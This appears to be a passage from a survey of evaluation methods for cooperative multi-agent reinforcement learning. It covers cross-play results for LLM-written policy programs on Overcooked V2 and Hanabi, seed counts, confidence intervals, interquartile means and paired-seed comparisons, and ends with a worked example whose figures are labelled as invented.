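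In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as programs. The models paired each program with a copy of itself to test it, then revised it, all without access to the simulator's source code. The table gives average returns on three layouts of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game. In each cell, the first number is for partners from the same run and the second for partners from other runs of the same method.

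| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172, 36 | 154, −55 | 145, −81 |
| Other-play | 149, 47 | 122, 4 | 121, −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22, 1 | 64, 46 | 35, 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198, 191 | 138, 137 | 161, 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200, 196 | 134, 134 | 174, 172 |

The programs' scores hardly drop with new partners. Programs written by the same language model may share habits that make them easier partners than unrelated programs, but Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different models also worked well together. For Hanabi, they gave the models written conventions that human players use. The resulting programs beat earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions, but scored below the best methods in self-play. Reinforcement learning guided by the programs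 closed most of that gap and also did best with bots trained on human games. The researchers did not test any of these policies with people.

Most cross-play experiments use one implementation of a method and change only the seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checks whether this makes the test too easy by comparing 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, so the usual test was adequate for this method and game. Wolski and colleagues also warn against treating every pairing as a separate result. Eight seeds give 28 pairs but only eight independent policies, and one weak policy lowers the scores of seven pairs. They therefore use each seed in only one pair when calculating confidence intervals.

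### Different teams and new layouts

*Coordination Matters* compares teams of different sizes and finds that larger teams generally have more conflicts. But it trains a new team for each size, so the results do not show whether a trained team can adapt to a change. To test that, the designer has to change the team without retraining it. Pandit and colleagues did this by taking a policy trained on pairs of robots and using it to control three.

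Losing an agent lowers the score even if the others react perfectly, so the designer needs a baseline for what the remaining agents can achieve. Suppose site A is worth 6, sites B and C are worth 2 each, and three agents cover them for a G of 10. If the agent at A fails and the others stay put, G falls to 4. Two agents could earn 8 by covering A and one other site, so 2 of the 6 points lost were unavoidable and the other 4 were lost because the remaining agents didn't react. In a larger task, the designer can get the baseline by training a team of the smaller size.

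The layouts used for testing should also be absent from training. SMACv2 creates new battles for testing but draws the units and positions from the same distributions as in training, so it tests agents on new combinations rather than new kinds of battle.

Robustness to noisy observations can also be a sign that agents ignore their surroundings. When Tessera and colleagues added noise to observations in two simple tasks, performance fell more in the task where the agents' actions depended more on what they saw.

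### Seeds, tuning and intervals

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers published from 2016 to 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training length.

The choice of maps could also change the conclusion. In the original SMAC data, QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) added 29 papers from 2022 and found that reporting of uncertainty had not meaningfully improved.

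Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten training runs per method, a fixed set of tasks and the same computing budget for tuning every method. In a comparison of rewards, adjusting the weights of reward terms counts as tuning. If a designer tries 50 sets of weights for a new reward but keeps the baseline's original weights, agents trained with the new reward may perform better only because it was tuned more.

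Results from only a few runs are very uncertain. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 95% confidence intervals of about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend summarising results with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They calculate its confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the runs within each task. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine results on Atari games, and several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

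Using the same seeds for both rewards can make a comparison more precise. If the scores under both rewards have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ across n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

If results under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, pairing the seeds reduces the variance of the estimated difference to a tenth. Sharma (2025) tested pairing in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* by adding a basic income to a simulated economy. The estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for paired seeds. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing helps only if seeds that do well under one condition tend to do well under the other. A new reward may change training so early that this no longer holds, so the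 designer should check the correlation.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A designer trains one set of robots on a difference reward and another on a team reward, using the same eight seeds for both, and measures the percentage of boxes each set delivers.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 72 | 31 | 70 | 74 | 69 | 75 | 71 | 78 | 67.5 |
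| Team reward | 64 | 62 | 66 | 61 | 65 | 63 | 60 | 63 | 63.0 |
| Gap | 8 | −31 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 15 | 4.5 |

The team reward leads by 64.0 to 57.7 after three seeds, but the difference reward leads by 67.5 to 63.0 after eight. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight seeds, and the team reward leads in all 21 that include seed 2.

With the first three seeds, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −60 to 47, which is wide enough for the designer to see that they shouldn't draw a conclusion. Seeds 6, 7 and 8 are more misleading because they give a gap of 12.7, with an interval of 7.5 to 17.8, without showing that training sometimes fails.

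Even with eight seeds, the interval for the average gap runs from −8 to 17. The interquartile means, 71.8 and 63.0, favour the difference reward more clearly, but only because they exclude the failed run. An occasional failure may not matter to a designer who can train several teams and keep the best, but all eight scores are relevant to one who can train only once.
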